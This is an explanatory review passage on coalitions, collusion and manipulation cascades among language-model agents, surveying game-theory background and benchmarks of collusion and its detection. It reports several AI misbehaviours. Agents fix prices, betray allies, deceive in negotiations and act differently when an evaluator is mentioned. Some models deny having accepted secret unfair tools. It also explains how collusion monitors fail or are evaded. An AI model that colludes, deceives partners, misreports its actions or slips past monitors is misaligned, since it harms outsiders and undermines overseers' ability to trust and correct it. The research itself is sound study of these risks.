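# Coalitions and the spread of manipulation among language-model agents

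## What are coalitions and manipulation cascades among language-model agents?

A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to continue or answer text. Developers turn it into an agent by letting it act in steps towards a goal, with tools, a memory or a way to send messages. A multi-agent system is a set of agents that share a task, a market, a game or a network and affect one another's results. Some of these agents may form a coalition and work together, sometimes at the expense of the rest. A cascade occurs when one agent influences a second, which influences a third, so that a false belief or a bad habit spreads through the group. It is called a manipulation cascade when deceit or pressure starts it.

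In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tend to reserve the word "agent" for more autonomous and goal-directed systems, though they concede that the line is not always clear.

### How agents affect one another

Messages are the most obvious way agents influence one another, but shared files can have as much influence. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, directed several swarms of agents to build a text-based fantasy game each. Every agent had its own virtual machine, and each swarm shared a discussion forum and a code repository. An agent that ignored the forum would still have had to work with the code the others wrote.

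Agents can also influence each other through votes. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Align Once*, used a team version of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each side gains by defecting, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Teammates deliberate and then vote on what the team does, so an agent that persuades a majority also binds the teammates it failed to convince. Some influence happens without any messages, as when a selling agent watches a rival's price and adjusts its own.

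### Shared, opposed and mixed interests

In a fully cooperative setting, every agent wants the same outcome. A common example is several agents maintaining one company's software. Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) point out in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* that in such work, sharing documentation or unblocking a teammate takes the helper almost no effort and benefits everyone. Hammond and colleagues speak of common interest only where agents have the same preferences over outcomes, like teammates who win or lose together. Two agents that both want the only prize on offer don't meet this condition, because each prefers the outcome in which it gets the prize.

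A competitive setting is one in which one side's gain is another's loss, as in poker. Two players have no one to ally with, but when there are three, two can share signals and take all of the third's money. A coalition can therefore benefit its members even when the players as a group have nothing to gain.

In a mixed-motive setting, the parties benefit from reaching an agreement but want different terms. For example, the buyer and seller of a used car both want a sale, but the buyer wants a lower price and the seller a higher one. O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues (2026) built a game of this kind for language models in *Cooperate to Compete*. Players negotiate in private while each pursues a secret objective. Because promises are not binding, alliances form and break as interests shift.

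### The terms

A coalition is two or more agents, but not all the agents in a system, that coordinate their actions for a shared end. The system's other agents are outsiders. A coalition becomes collusive when its coordination harms the joint objective (the result the designer wants the whole system to achieve), breaks the rules or disadvantages outsiders.

Many definitions of collusion require more. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) lists a secret agreement, an intention to work together, and mutual benefit at others' expense as common elements. It also gives a simpler definition, under which agents collude against a victim if they act to benefit jointly at the victim's expense. There is good reason to prefer the simpler definition for software. Hammond and colleagues note that intent is hard to ascribe to simpler AI systems, and that the usual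 distinction between explicit collusion, where the parties communicate, and tacit collusion, where they do not, may not hold for agents that communicate in ways unlike ours. *Stop Reducing Responsibility in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems to Local Alignment* (2025) also counts agents that settle on a joint strategy without exchanging messages, and cites experiments in which competing language-model agents divided a market without being told to.

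A drawback of a wide definition is that it counts some behavior as collusion even when it isn't wrongdoing. For example, two players who gang up on a third in a game that permits alliances are colluding without cheating anyone.

Persuasion is any message or action, honest or not, meant to change another agent's belief or choice. Manipulation is persuasion by deception, false authority, pressure or exploited trust. An agent that tells a colleague to use the older version because the new one failed its test is persuading. This becomes manipulation if the new version actually passed, or if the agent falsely claims to speak for the project's owner.

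A cascade is a chain in which influenced agents go on to influence others. It snowballs, or speeds up, when each new adopter makes further adoption more likely. A claim may well snowball if agents believe it more readily as more colleagues repeat it, but a rumour that each agent passes to exactly one other never does.

### Four cases

Suppose five agents are preparing a market study, and two of them agree that one will gather figures and the other will check them. These two form a coalition because they coordinate without the other three. They are not colluding, because the study improves and nobody loses. It would become collusion if the same two hid their best sources to make their own chapter look better than the rest.

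A price cartel is collusion by almost any definition. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) relays a report by Andon Labs on Vending-Bench, a business simulation in which the model Claude Opus 4.6 proposed common price levels to rival agents and later noted privately that its coordination had worked. Sellers that accept such an offer form a coalition at the buyers' expense. If every seller joins, the group is still a coalition only because the buyers are also part of the market. A cartel doesn't require manipulation, since a proposal to charge the same price can be entirely frank, and it doesn't even require a proposal. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, which began to adopt adaptive pricing algorithms widely in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competitors, and the likeliest explanation is that the algorithms had learned to keep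 prices up.

If one agent misreads a delivery date and enters it in a shared file, and all the others copy it, that is a cascade but nothing else on the list. The agents weren't coordinating for a shared end, and nobody deceived anybody. Hammond and colleagues ran a small experiment on unintentional errors like this. They took 100 news articles, had GPT-4 write ten factual questions about each, and had the older GPT-3.5 rewrite every article repeatedly in different styles. After each rewrite, GPT-3.5 answered the questions using the new text. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. Part of that loss may be facts that a version for teenagers left out, which is a milder fault than getting them wrong, but the articles still lost information without any agent intending it.

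The hardest case is a lie that others repeat in good faith. For example, an agent might falsely claim that the security team has approved a download, and its colleagues might repeat the claim because they believe it. The first agent is manipulating, while its colleagues are persuading honestly, but they spread the manipulation further than the first agent could have alone. This is a cascade but not a coalition, because the colleagues do not share the first agent's goal or know that it has one. Only the false claim spreads in this example, but the method can spread too, when an agent that gave in to pressure starts to pressure others. Agents can then become manipulators without anyone having told them to manipulate.

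### Where the questions come from

Game theorists have studied coalitions since the field began, and much of their theory assumes that partners can make binding contracts. The parlour game So Long Sucker, which Mel Hausner, John Nash, Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik devised around 1950, has no such contracts. Each of four players starts with seven chips of one colour. A player lays a chip on the table or on an existing pile, then gives the next move to someone whose colour is missing from that pile. When two chips of the same colour are played in a row on a pile, the owner of that colour captures the pile, removes one chip from play and keeps the rest. A player who has the move but no chips is out unless another player gives them some. The last player left wins. The rules allow coalitions of any form and set no penalty for breaking them (Hausner, Nash and colleagues, 1964, *So Long Sucker*).

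*So Long Sucker* (De Carufel and Jerade, 2024) works through a position that shows why players need deals. Yellow has the move and few chips left. Red asks Yellow to start a new pile with a blue chip and pass the move to Red. Red needs this help to capture another pile, and promises to give Yellow the yellow chip inside it. But Red would capture the pile before handing over the chip, so Yellow has only Red's word that it will get the chip.

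Only one player can survive, so someone must eventually break their word. Shubik (2017), in *Game Theory at Princeton, 1949-1955*, recalls that a winner had to join a coalition and double-cross a partner at some point. Nash once double-crossed John McCarthy, later a founder of artificial intelligence research, and McCarthy used his few remaining moves to punish him. Nash protested that McCarthy could have seen, with a little calculation, that the betrayal was in Nash's interest.

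Language models have since played this four-player game. In *We Made AI Play a 1950s Betrayal Game*, a self-published project from 2026, the model Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly offered to keep an ally's chips safe in an "alliance bank", promised to return them, and then declared the bank closed. According to the project, Gemini did this more through omission and framing than through outright falsehoods, which makes it a clear example of manipulation by exploiting trust. In 16 games among four copies of Gemini, the bank never appeared, and the copies took turns fairly.

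The numbers deserve less weight than the transcripts. *SLS-Bench v1*, the project's own ranking page, calls its data exploratory. Gemini's 70% win rate in the longest version comes from ten games, and an earlier write-up, *So Long Sucker*, reported 90%. People who finished a game against three models won 88.4% of the time. A game that rewards betrayal can show that a model is able to betray, but it is weak evidence of how often the model would do so elsewhere.

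The idea of a cascade comes from research on people. In 1992 Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch showed how sensible people can all make the same wrong choice. For example, suppose diners choose in turn between two restaurants. Each has a private hint that is right two times in three, and each sees the earlier choices but not the hints behind them. If the evidence is evenly balanced, a diner follows the private hint. If the first two diners pick the same place, the third should follow them even against a contrary hint, because two hints outweigh one. The fourth diner faces the same evidence, since the third's choice added no information, and so does everyone after that. If the first two disagree, their choices cancel out and the process starts again. The chance of two wrong hints in a row is one in nine and the chance of two right ones is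 four in nine, so one queue in five settles on the worse restaurant, even though nobody lied and everybody reasoned well.

Hammond and colleagues combined these ideas for AI agents in February 2025. They classify failures by whether cooperation is desirable and how far the agents' objectives agree. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same objectives. In one of their experiments, two models, one trained on American rules for making way for an ambulance and the other on Indian rules, failed to clear its path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training. Conflict is a failure to cooperate when objectives only partly overlap, as when agents that share a lake catch all its fish. Collusion is cooperation that is unwanted.

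That scheme fits a cartel better than it fits a clique inside a team. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) study agents with a common task, some of which form a coalition, pursue secondary goals and degrade the joint result. The researchers measure this loss against the cooperative optimum. The designer wants all the agents to cooperate but gets cooperation only among some of them. Hammond and colleagues' definition also covers this case, because it includes agents whose interests are compatible but whose particular way of cooperating is undesirable.

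### Combining against others, and spreading

Hammond and colleagues classify cascades separately from coalitions. They place the spread of errors under network effects, a risk factor that is largely independent of the agents' precise incentives. The distinction is worth keeping because discussions of AI agents often fail to separate the claim that some agents combine against others from the claim that bad behaviour spreads.

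A coalition can exist without a cascade, as when two sellers fix a price for years and no third seller copies them. Behaviour can also spread between agents that have formed no coalition, and the effect can be welcome. Hsing and colleagues trained a single agent on another model's cooperative reasoning and persuasive dialogue, and found that it passed cooperative behaviour on to untrained agents through conversation alone. A group can also go wrong without a bad first agent. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint et al., 2026) reports that interaction among models can magnify individual biases, create new ones or overturn individual models' preferences, and that these effects change with group size in unexpected ways.

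A coalition may start a cascade to win outsiders' votes, and a cascade may bring a coalition new members, but each claim needs its own evidence. Evidence for a coalition is coordination among some of the agents. To show collusion, an observer also has to find that this coordination harms the other agents or the common task, or undermines the rules. A cascade requires evidence that agents changed after contact with others and then changed other agents.

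## How can one tell that agents have formed a coalition?

If two agents take the two best jobs on a list, they may have made a deal, or each may have chosen well independently. To tell the difference, an observer has to know what the agents would have done without a deal. Colosseum, Nakamura and colleagues' auditing framework for agents with a common task, provides that comparison in two ways. Its tasks have an exact formula for success, so an observer can calculate what other choices would have scored. It also runs the same team on the same problem with and without a private channel between two of the agents.

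### A task with an exact score

Colosseum's tasks are distributed constraint optimization problems, in which several agents each control part of a solution and the value of one agent's decision depends on what the others decide. Each problem has five parts, ⟨A, X, D, F, α⟩. A is the set of agents, X is the set of decisions, and D is the set of options for each decision. F is a set of scoring functions f_1 to f_K, and α is the mapping from each decision to the agent that controls it. An assignment x picks one option for every decision. Its total score is F(x) = f_1(x) + … + f_K(x), where each scoring function depends on only some of the decisions. The agents are supposed to find the assignment with the highest total.

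One environment imitates Jira, a program that software companies use to assign work. Each agent represents an engineer and may claim one ticket or none. The team earns points for every claimed ticket, with more for urgent ones, and loses points for the work involved and for duplicate claims. The deduction for work is larger if the ticket doesn't match the agent's skills or takes longer than the agent has available. Each agent knows only its own deductions, so the agents take turns sending messages for several rounds before each makes its choice. In the other two environments, agents schedule meetings or move patients and supplies through hospitals.

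This setup is deliberately much simpler than most real work. Each agent acts only once, so later events can't explain a bad result. An observer can also replace one agent's choice with a different one and recalculate the score without running the models again.

### The designer's objective and the coalition's

Nakamura and colleagues write F_n for the joint objective, which they call the nominal objective. A coalition may have a second objective, F_c, which the designer doesn't see. Members may care about both, so the framework gives them a mixed objective:

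(1 − λ)F_n + λF_c

The number λ runs from 0, where an agent cares only about the team's result, to 1, where it cares only about the coalition's. Suppose two agents can steer the team towards plan A, which is worth 10 to the team and 2 to the pair, or plan B, which is worth 7 to the team and 6 to the pair. The mixed value of plan A is 10(1 − λ) + 2λ = 10 − 8λ, and that of plan B is 7(1 − λ) + 6λ = 7 − λ. The pair prefers plan B when λ is above 3/7, or about 0.43, and the team then gets 3 points less than it would under plan A.

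No agent calculates λ. The researchers set an intended value through the wording of the instructions and infer the actual value from what the agents say and do. They define unprompted collusion as an intended value of 0 with an actual value above 0, meaning that the agents behave as if they had a collusive goal even though the instructions contain none. Since nobody can observe the actual λ directly, a finding of unprompted collusion is only as reliable as the measures of behavior used to infer it.

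The framework's basic measure is the damage to the team. A coalition is "Δ-collusive" if its choices, combined with baseline choices for everyone else, leave the team's score F_n at least Δ below a reference result. In principle the reference is the best possible assignment, but in practice it is what the same team achieves in normal operation. Taken alone, this definition is too wide, because two agents that plan badly can lower the score by Δ without having agreed on anything. It is also too narrow, since it misses agents that divert the best work to themselves without lowering the total. The researchers therefore allow other measures in place of F_n, including one that compares coalition members with outsiders.

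### Regret and coalition advantage

An agent's regret is the best reward it could have received, given what the other agents chose, minus the reward it did receive. Coalition advantage is the average regret of agents outside the coalition minus the average regret of its members.

Suppose a team has four agents, two of them in a coalition. The members' regrets are 0.1 and 0.1, which average 0.1. The outsiders' regrets are 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.3. The coalition advantage is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2, so the members came closer than the outsiders to the best they could have done. A negative number would mean that the outsiders came closer. (Some of the published charts rescale the measure so that 0.5 is a tie.)

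Coalition advantage measures how losses are distributed, not how large they are. If everyone's regret in this example rose by 0.3, the advantage would still be 0.2, although all four agents would have missed more of what they could have earned. Nakamura and colleagues therefore also report the whole team's regret.

Coalition advantage can also miss a coalition that leaves outsiders with only poor choices, because it takes the other agents' choices as given. Suppose the coalition claims the two best tickets and each outsider then takes the best one left. If the penalty for duplicate claims is high enough, no outsider could have done better by choosing differently, so the outsiders' regret is zero even though the coalition took the best work. The measure is better at detecting coalitions that talk outsiders into poor choices.

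### The private channel and its control

To test for unprompted collusion, the researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel and kept everyone's instructions the same. The agents got no hint that they should collude, and the instructions presented the private channel in the same way as the public one. In the control runs, the agents had the same problem and instructions but all shared a single public channel. Any consistent difference between the two sets of runs should therefore come from the private channel.

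A third set of runs showed what deliberate collusion looks like. The two agents were told in their instructions that they belonged to a secret coalition and had to maximize its joint reward.

The researchers tested nineteen models, each with ten random seeds, which fix the details of the problem and the order in which agents speak. They measured the agents' actions by coalition advantage. To assess the agents' messages, they had another model, GPT-5.4, rate the evidence of collusion from 0 to 5, and averaged its ratings over three sets of questions.

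| Change from the control runs | Ordinary instructions | Instructions to collude |
|---|---|---|
| Coalition advantage rose | 57.89% of models | 78.95% of models |
| Judge's score rose by at least 1 point | 10.53% of models | 78.95% of models |

### Does the headline result hold up?

Without any instruction to collude, 11 of 19 models (57.89%) had a greater advantage with a private channel than without one. This is weak evidence that the channel had an effect. If the channel made no difference and each model's advantage was equally likely to rise or fall, 11 or more would rise about 32% of the time, though Nakamura and colleagues don't make this calculation. With instructions to collude, 15 of 19 models gained, and 15 or more would do so by chance only about 1% of the time.

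Counting rises gives a small rise as much weight as a large fall. The paper's significance tests take size into account and give a similar result. On average, coalition advantage rose by 0.31 with the private channel, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.52 to 1.19. The one-sided p-value is 0.25, meaning that an average rise at least this large would occur about a quarter of the time if the channel had no effect. The experiment therefore found no reliable change in what the agents did, but it doesn't prove that the channel is harmless, because the interval includes some sizeable gains.

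It did find a change in what they said, with the judge's score rising by 0.51 on average (interval 0.35 to 0.71, p < 0.0001). The paper's main text says that the ordinary instructions led to more hidden collusion, in which agents act collusively without sounding collusive. The appendix instead says that a private channel reliably produces collusive talk but no reliable gain from actions. The appendix's interpretation is better supported, because the main text's comparison of 57.89% with 10.53% uses a much lower bar for actions than for words. Any rise in advantage counts, but the judge's score has to rise by a full point.

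GPT-4.1-mini is the one possible exception. Over 50 seeds, the private channel raised its coalition advantage by 2.18, with an interval from 0.07 to 4.30. But the researchers chose this model because its advantage had risen a lot in the first ten seeds. If the 50 seeds include those ten, as the description suggests, some of the luck that got the model chosen also raises the final estimate. The researchers call the result exploratory, and a fresh set of seeds would be a fairer test. They also report that larger models tended to gain less from the private channel than smaller ones did.

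### What the judge may be picking up

The rise in the judge's score is statistically solid, but it is less clear that the score measures collusion. The paper presents one private message from a classroom task as unprompted collusion. In it, an agent tells a partner that it will copy the posters, because the job is urgent and suits its skills, and suggests that the partner do something else to avoid duplicates. A good colleague would write the same message, whereas an agent instructed to collude suggests that the pair keep nudging the others towards the posters so that the two of them can avoid the heavy work.

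On the judge's simplest scale, a score of 2 means mild coordination that could be normal cooperation. If two agents start dividing up work in private, their score could rise from 0 to 2 without either of them doing anything wrong. A few runs like that would raise the average by half a point.

An agent's style may also affect its score. When the researchers added the private channel, the score stayed the same for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which was terse, but rose for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was wordier and more inclined to coordinate. In a published extract, one Claude agent compares costs with another and suggests that the one with the lower cost take the ticket, which is what the designer wants. A smaller judge, GPT-5.4-nano, gave lower scores and found less unprompted collusion.

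The researchers also compared the judge with three human annotators, who rated 36 transcripts without knowing which condition each came from. On the simplest question, whether collusion had occurred, the rank correlation between the judge and the typical human rating was 0.67, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It fell to 0.37 on whether agents had tried to tamper with decisions in other channels, and to 0.42 on persuasion, deception or manipulation across channels. The annotators also disagreed more with each other on these two questions. The judge may therefore rank transcripts about as well as one person would. But a correct ranking doesn't show where harmless coordination ends and collusion begins, and the unprompted result depends on where that line is drawn.

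### Words without actions, and actions without words

Nakamura and colleagues distinguish three kinds of collusion. In direct collusion, the members discuss a plan against the common objective and gain an advantage by carrying it out. In hidden collusion, their actions favor the coalition but their messages look innocent. In attempted collusion, or "collusion on paper", the members make a collusive plan but then mostly choose ordinary actions.

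Two agents running Kimi-K2-Instruct gave an example of collusion on paper. They were instructed to collude in the Jira environment but gained little. To test whether outsiders were claiming the good tickets first, the researchers let the two colluders act before everyone else. This hardly helped, and the colluders still didn't take the better choices open to them. More aggressive instructions didn't help either. Telling the pair to maximize its joint reward produced a larger advantage than telling it to deceive and manipulate the others.

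An observer who reads only transcripts would treat these agents as a serious threat, although they did little damage. Such an observer can also easily miss real collusion, because colluders don't have to reveal themselves in public. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, simulated committees of three to eight agents that discuss a case for four rounds and then vote between a fair option and one that a hidden group wants. In 57% of the attempts at collusion, no colluder argued for the group's option in public before the vote. Their best detector based on public positions caught only 5% of attempts when they allowed it one false alarm per hundred honest episodes.

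Looking only at results is also a problem because they often arrive too late and can have innocent causes. Among the same committees, a simple rule that checked for votes for the hidden group's option separated the colluding ones from the honest ones almost perfectly after the vote, but detected nothing before it. Two agents may also do better than their teammates because they drew easier tickets or had more useful skills. When the messages contain no sign of collusion, the members' gain is the only evidence of it, and a single run can't show whether that gain came from collusion or luck, so the observer needs many runs with a control.

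Across the nineteen models, the agents' messages did not predict their actions well enough to replace measuring those actions. The correlation between the rise in the judge's score and the rise in coalition advantage was −0.24 with ordinary instructions and −0.14 with instructions to collude. Neither figure differs reliably from zero, so there is no sign that models whose messages sounded more collusive gained more, though nineteen models are too few to rule out a moderate link in either direction.

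### Inferring alliances from conversation

In Colosseum, the researchers created the private channel, so they always know which agents might be colluding. In an open market or game, an observer would first have to find the coalition. *Dynamic Coalition Structure Detection in Natural Language-based Interactions* (Kulkarni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tried to do this for people playing Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. The players negotiate in private pairs and then all reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep a promise.

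Kulkarni and colleagues define an agreement as two players, one unit from each, and a move for each unit. A coalition is a set of agreements that the players keep. A player can belong to several coalitions at once, so coalitions need not divide the players into separate groups.

The first step is to find the agreements. Suppose Italy and Austria discuss an Italian fleet in a game of Diplomacy. A language model, GPT-4o, lists the places they mention. A second model, trained on Diplomacy games, predicts the fleet's next move with and without the conversation. If the conversation makes a move to the Eastern Mediterranean much more likely, and the players mentioned that sea, they have probably agreed on the move. A simple classifier then uses these predictions to decide whether they agreed.

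The researchers labelled five games by hand to test the method. Of the agreements it reported, 63% were real, and it found 48% of all the real ones. GPT-4o alone found 47%, but only 26% of the agreements it reported were real. So the prediction step removed many false alarms without finding many more agreements. The method still missed over half of the real agreements, even though it had access to every private message.

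The second step estimates which agreements the players will keep. For each player, the method multiplies the agreement's strategic value to that player by the player's estimate of how likely the partner is to keep it. It then multiplies the two players' scores together, so an agreement scores low if either side has little reason to keep it, even if the conversation sounded friendly.

To test the score, the researchers mixed each detected agreement with alternatives in which the same units made different moves. The score ranked the detected agreement first about 74% of the time when the players later kept it, and 26% of the time when they broke it. A ranking based on strategic value alone did about equally well on kept and broken agreements. But this larger test relied on agreements detected in the first step, many of which may never have existed. If a player makes the predicted move for their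 own reasons, that still counts as a kept promise.

This approach can find a coalition without knowing its members in advance, which Colosseum can't do. However, it assumes that players make all their agreements in messages the observer can read. It also needs models trained on many human games, and a new market or workplace wouldn't have comparable records. And since Diplomacy permits alliances, finding one there isn't evidence of wrongdoing.

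### Comparing what an agent does, thinks and says

An agent that keeps a deal for now may already be planning to break it. *M3-BENCH* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2026) scores agents in three ways across 24 games with partly conflicting interests. Fixed rules score the agent's actions, a judge model (Claude Opus 4.5) scores the reasons the agent gives for each decision, and a judge also labels each message with a category such as promise, threat or deception. The researchers tested eleven models and fifty people.

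One example comes from a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma between Kimi-K2-Thinking and GPT-5.1, in which both knew when the game would end. Kimi cooperated for nine rounds and defected in the tenth, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Its earlier moves gave little warning, but an observer who read its stated reasons could have suspected the betrayal before it happened. On a scale from 0 to 100, the judge's rating of self-interest in those reasons rose from 34 in the first three rounds to 63 in rounds four to nine, and then to 94. The rating for the strength of Kimi's commitments fell from 79 to 55 and then to 22. Kimi still sounded friendly, but it avoided any clear promise about the last round.

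The benchmark also gives each agent a mismatch score, σ, the standard deviation of its three scores. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with communication, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 93 for actions, 91 for reasoning and 90 for messages, which gives a σ of 0.012 on a scale from 0 to 1. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale scored 92, 97 and 72, which gives a σ of 0.108. People were more consistent than most models in the harder games, even where they earned less.

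A high σ is a poor test for a coalition, though. The three scores partly measure how well the agent plays, so a clever agent that communicates badly gets a high σ without deceiving anyone. Xie and colleagues found this pattern in all three models they class as reasoning models. Two agents that plan a cartel, discuss it openly and carry it out would be consistent, so their σ would be low. The benchmark includes an auction in which four bidders have a channel for collusion, but σ measures one agent at a time and can't show that two bidders acted together. The separate scores and the transcript are more useful here than σ.

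An agent's stated reasons may also be incomplete or false. Xie and colleagues acknowledge this and treat the reasoning score as a measure of what the agent says about its decisions, not the computation behind them. An agent that promises to cooperate and then defects is worth flagging whatever the real cause. But an agent that has learned to write harmless-sounding explanations could go undetected.

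### The limits of the Colosseum test

Colosseum's single-step tasks leave out much of what keeps coalitions together, because agents can't return favors later or punish a partner for breaking a deal. If a member gives up a good ticket now in return for help later, its regret goes up and the coalition looks less successful than it is. Coalitions might form more readily when agents interact repeatedly, but single-step tasks can't test this.

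Most of the teams also consisted of copies of one model. Copies may coordinate more easily because they tend to reason alike, or they may compete for the same ticket. A company that mixes models from several developers, with different tools and permissions, could see more collusion or less. The researchers also didn't measure whether the models recognized the task as a test and behaved better as a result.

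The researchers' evidence is much stronger because they already knew who the members were. A team of six has 56 possible coalitions of two to five agents. If an auditor checked each one with a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time, they would get almost three false alarms on average from an honest team. A large advantage for one pair is therefore much weaker evidence of a coalition if the auditor noticed the pair only because of that advantage.

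The most serious problem for the unprompted result is that a private channel lets two agents keep secrets but also gives them more chances to talk. Better-informed agents make better choices, so a pair could gain an advantage without trying to harm anyone. Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects. One way to do so would be to give the same two agents the same number of extra messages in a channel that everyone can read. If their advantage were just as large, secrecy wouldn't be the cause.

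Mohsin and Rahman use a related control. In some of their committees, a few agents have a private channel and extra instructions but an honest purpose, so a monitor that reacts to private talk alone raises a false alarm. Other agents refuse an instruction to collude. This second control exposed a weakness in monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its messages, the approach that *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* proposes. The existing monitor had separated colluders from honest agents almost perfectly, but it did no better than chance at separating colluders from refusers, because it had mostly learned to recognize the instruction to collude.

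Unprompted collusion is particularly hard to detect for a monitor that relies on recognizing an instruction to collude, because there is no such instruction. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents identical prompts, let each decide whether to join, and trained a new monitor on those decisions. With the instruction removed from the text, the monitor ranked a joiner above a refuser 73% of the time (guessing would give 50%). When they allowed one false alarm per hundred honest episodes, it caught 45% of the attempts.

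## Do agents form coalitions when nobody tells them to?

Agents do form coalitions without being told to, but how often depends heavily on how much the setup encourages them. In Colosseum, where the only encouragement was a private channel, Nakamura and colleagues found more collusive talk but no reliable change in what agents did. Other researchers have encouraged agents more strongly by offering them a secret advantage, letting them bargain, or putting them in markets where high prices are profitable. In one experiment, most pairs of agents worked together in a way the rules forbade, even though nobody had mentioned a partnership.

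### Offering an unfair advantage

In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered agents a secret tool and told them it was unfair to the other players. An agent could refuse without penalty. If it accepted, it named a partner, and the two got the tool only if the partner also agreed. The two tools were a private channel and a series of hints on how to help each other.

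The agents played two games. Liar's Bar is a four-player bluffing game. A player lays one to three cards face down and claims that they match the round's target card. Only the next player may challenge the claim, so a player whose partner is next can bluff safely. Whoever loses a challenge pulls the trigger of an imaginary revolver with one bullet in six chambers. In Cleanup, players collect apples that grow only while somebody keeps a river clean, and they can freeze a neighbour for five steps.

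Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, always refused, but both often accepted when the offer used neutral wording. This wording still described a private, exclusive tool, but left out the word "unfair" and any talk of eliminating other players. The four smallest models each received 500 offers of each tool and accepted all 4,000. The larger models each received 100 offers of each tool.

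Zeng and Rudzicz later made 50 offers of each kind to four newer models, which were also sensitive to the wording:

| Acceptance rate (%) | Channel, "unfair" | Channel, neutral | Hints, "unfair" | Hints, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0 | 58 | 0 | 90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 49 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 100 | 28 | 100 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 100 | 68 | 100 |
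| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 56 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

A refusal of the "unfair" offer is therefore weak evidence that a model would refuse the tool itself, and anyone who wanted agents to collude would be unlikely to label the tool unfair. Mentioning an evaluator also changed the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's acceptance of the "unfair" hints fell from 68% to 36% when the prompt said that an outside evaluator could inspect its decision. Claude Sonnet 5 refused even the neutral offers whenever the prompt mentioned an evaluator, including one that could not see the decision.

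The agents' explanations show that many of them understood the tool was unfair. GPT-4.1 often acknowledged this and accepted the tool because it would help to win. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited fairness when it refused, but it also refused two tools that every player could use on equal terms, so its refusals weren't purely about fairness. Qwen2.5-72B accepted those fair tools every time.

Some of the four newer models also denied having accepted a tool when Zeng and Rudzicz asked them about it. The models almost always told the truth if an observer could check the record. When the observer saw only the agent's own report, Claude Sonnet 5 denied every acceptance of a secret tool, the two GPT models denied some, and Claude Opus 5 denied none. Sonnet 5 often denied accepting fair tools as well, so it may not have been trying to hide unfairness specifically.

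An agent that accepts a tool forms a coalition only if a partner agrees. When GPT-4.1 accepted the hints, it chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as its partner 97% of the time. Claude always refused, so only 3% of GPT-4.1's offers led to a coalition.

Zeng and Rudzicz tested the effects of alliances in games among four small models, running each condition three times. In Liar's Bar, partners with a private channel challenged other players' claims 31% of the time, down from 98%. Their average score rose from 10.3 to 31.8 points per game, while the outsiders' score stayed at about 3. In Cleanup, the partners gained nothing, but the outsiders' score fell from 5.5 to 0.3. The partners froze other players about as often as before, so they probably stopped freezing each other and concentrated on the outsiders.

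The private channel is better evidence of initiative than the hints, because the hints spelled out how to collude. Agents with the channel wrote their own pacts, and 74% of their 1,869 messages in Liar's Bar included a promise not to challenge the partner. But the original offer had already suggested using the tool against the other players. These experiments show that many agents will accept an invitation to collude. They are much weaker evidence that agents would think of colluding themselves.

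### Alliances that the rules allow

Cooperate to Compete, a conquest game by O'Neill and colleagues, makes alliances useful without offering anyone a secret advantage. Four players fight over twelve territories, and each has a secret objective of controlling two diagonally opposite regions. A player sees only the territories it holds or borders. Once per turn it can open a private negotiation of up to eight messages, and it can send troops to help an opponent. The first player to reach its objective wins alone.

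The researchers used six models from the Gemini, Grok and GPT families. Forty people played 82 games in total, each against three agents, and the researchers then ran games among agents from the same starting positions. Including further experiments, they collected over 1,100 games and 16,000 private conversations.

Agents reached a deal in 94% of their negotiations. People did so in 83.5% according to the paper's detailed results, or 73.5% according to its introduction. Agents also promised troops about six times as often per deal as people. Yet people won 41.5% of their games, compared with 22% for the average agent and 44.6% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

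People kept 65% of their agreements and agents kept 70%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro, at 78%, was significantly more reliable than people. In one version of the abstract, O'Neill and colleagues describe people as less reliable than agents in general, but in the conference version they limit the claim to the top human players and the top model.

The agents kept most agreements, but their private reasoning suggests that they sent a deceptive message in 20% of negotiations. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 31%. In one game, Yellow hid from Blue that their objectives conflicted, allied with both Blue and Green, and then persuaded Blue to attack Green. After Blue betrayed Yellow, Yellow pretended to forgive Blue, accepted its support again, and then betrayed it to win.

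Alliances also affected who won. An agent that couldn't negotiate won 12.3% of its games, compared with 22.2% for an agent that could. Its three opponents could still make deals with each other, so the gap shows roughly how much being an outsider lowers an agent's win rate. An agent restricted to a single partner won 16.7%.

Nobody told these agents whom to ally with or against, but the game gave them a negotiation channel and a reason to use it, and forming alliances was a normal part of play. The same was true in *Shall We Team Up* (2024), an earlier experiment in which competing agents discussed a number-choosing game before making their choices. The default instruction told them to discuss anything they liked and said they need not follow others' ideas, while another version explicitly told them to cooperate. Comparing the two can separate willingness to cooperate from obedience, but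 even the default version prompts agents to talk before they compete.

### Sellers that keep prices up

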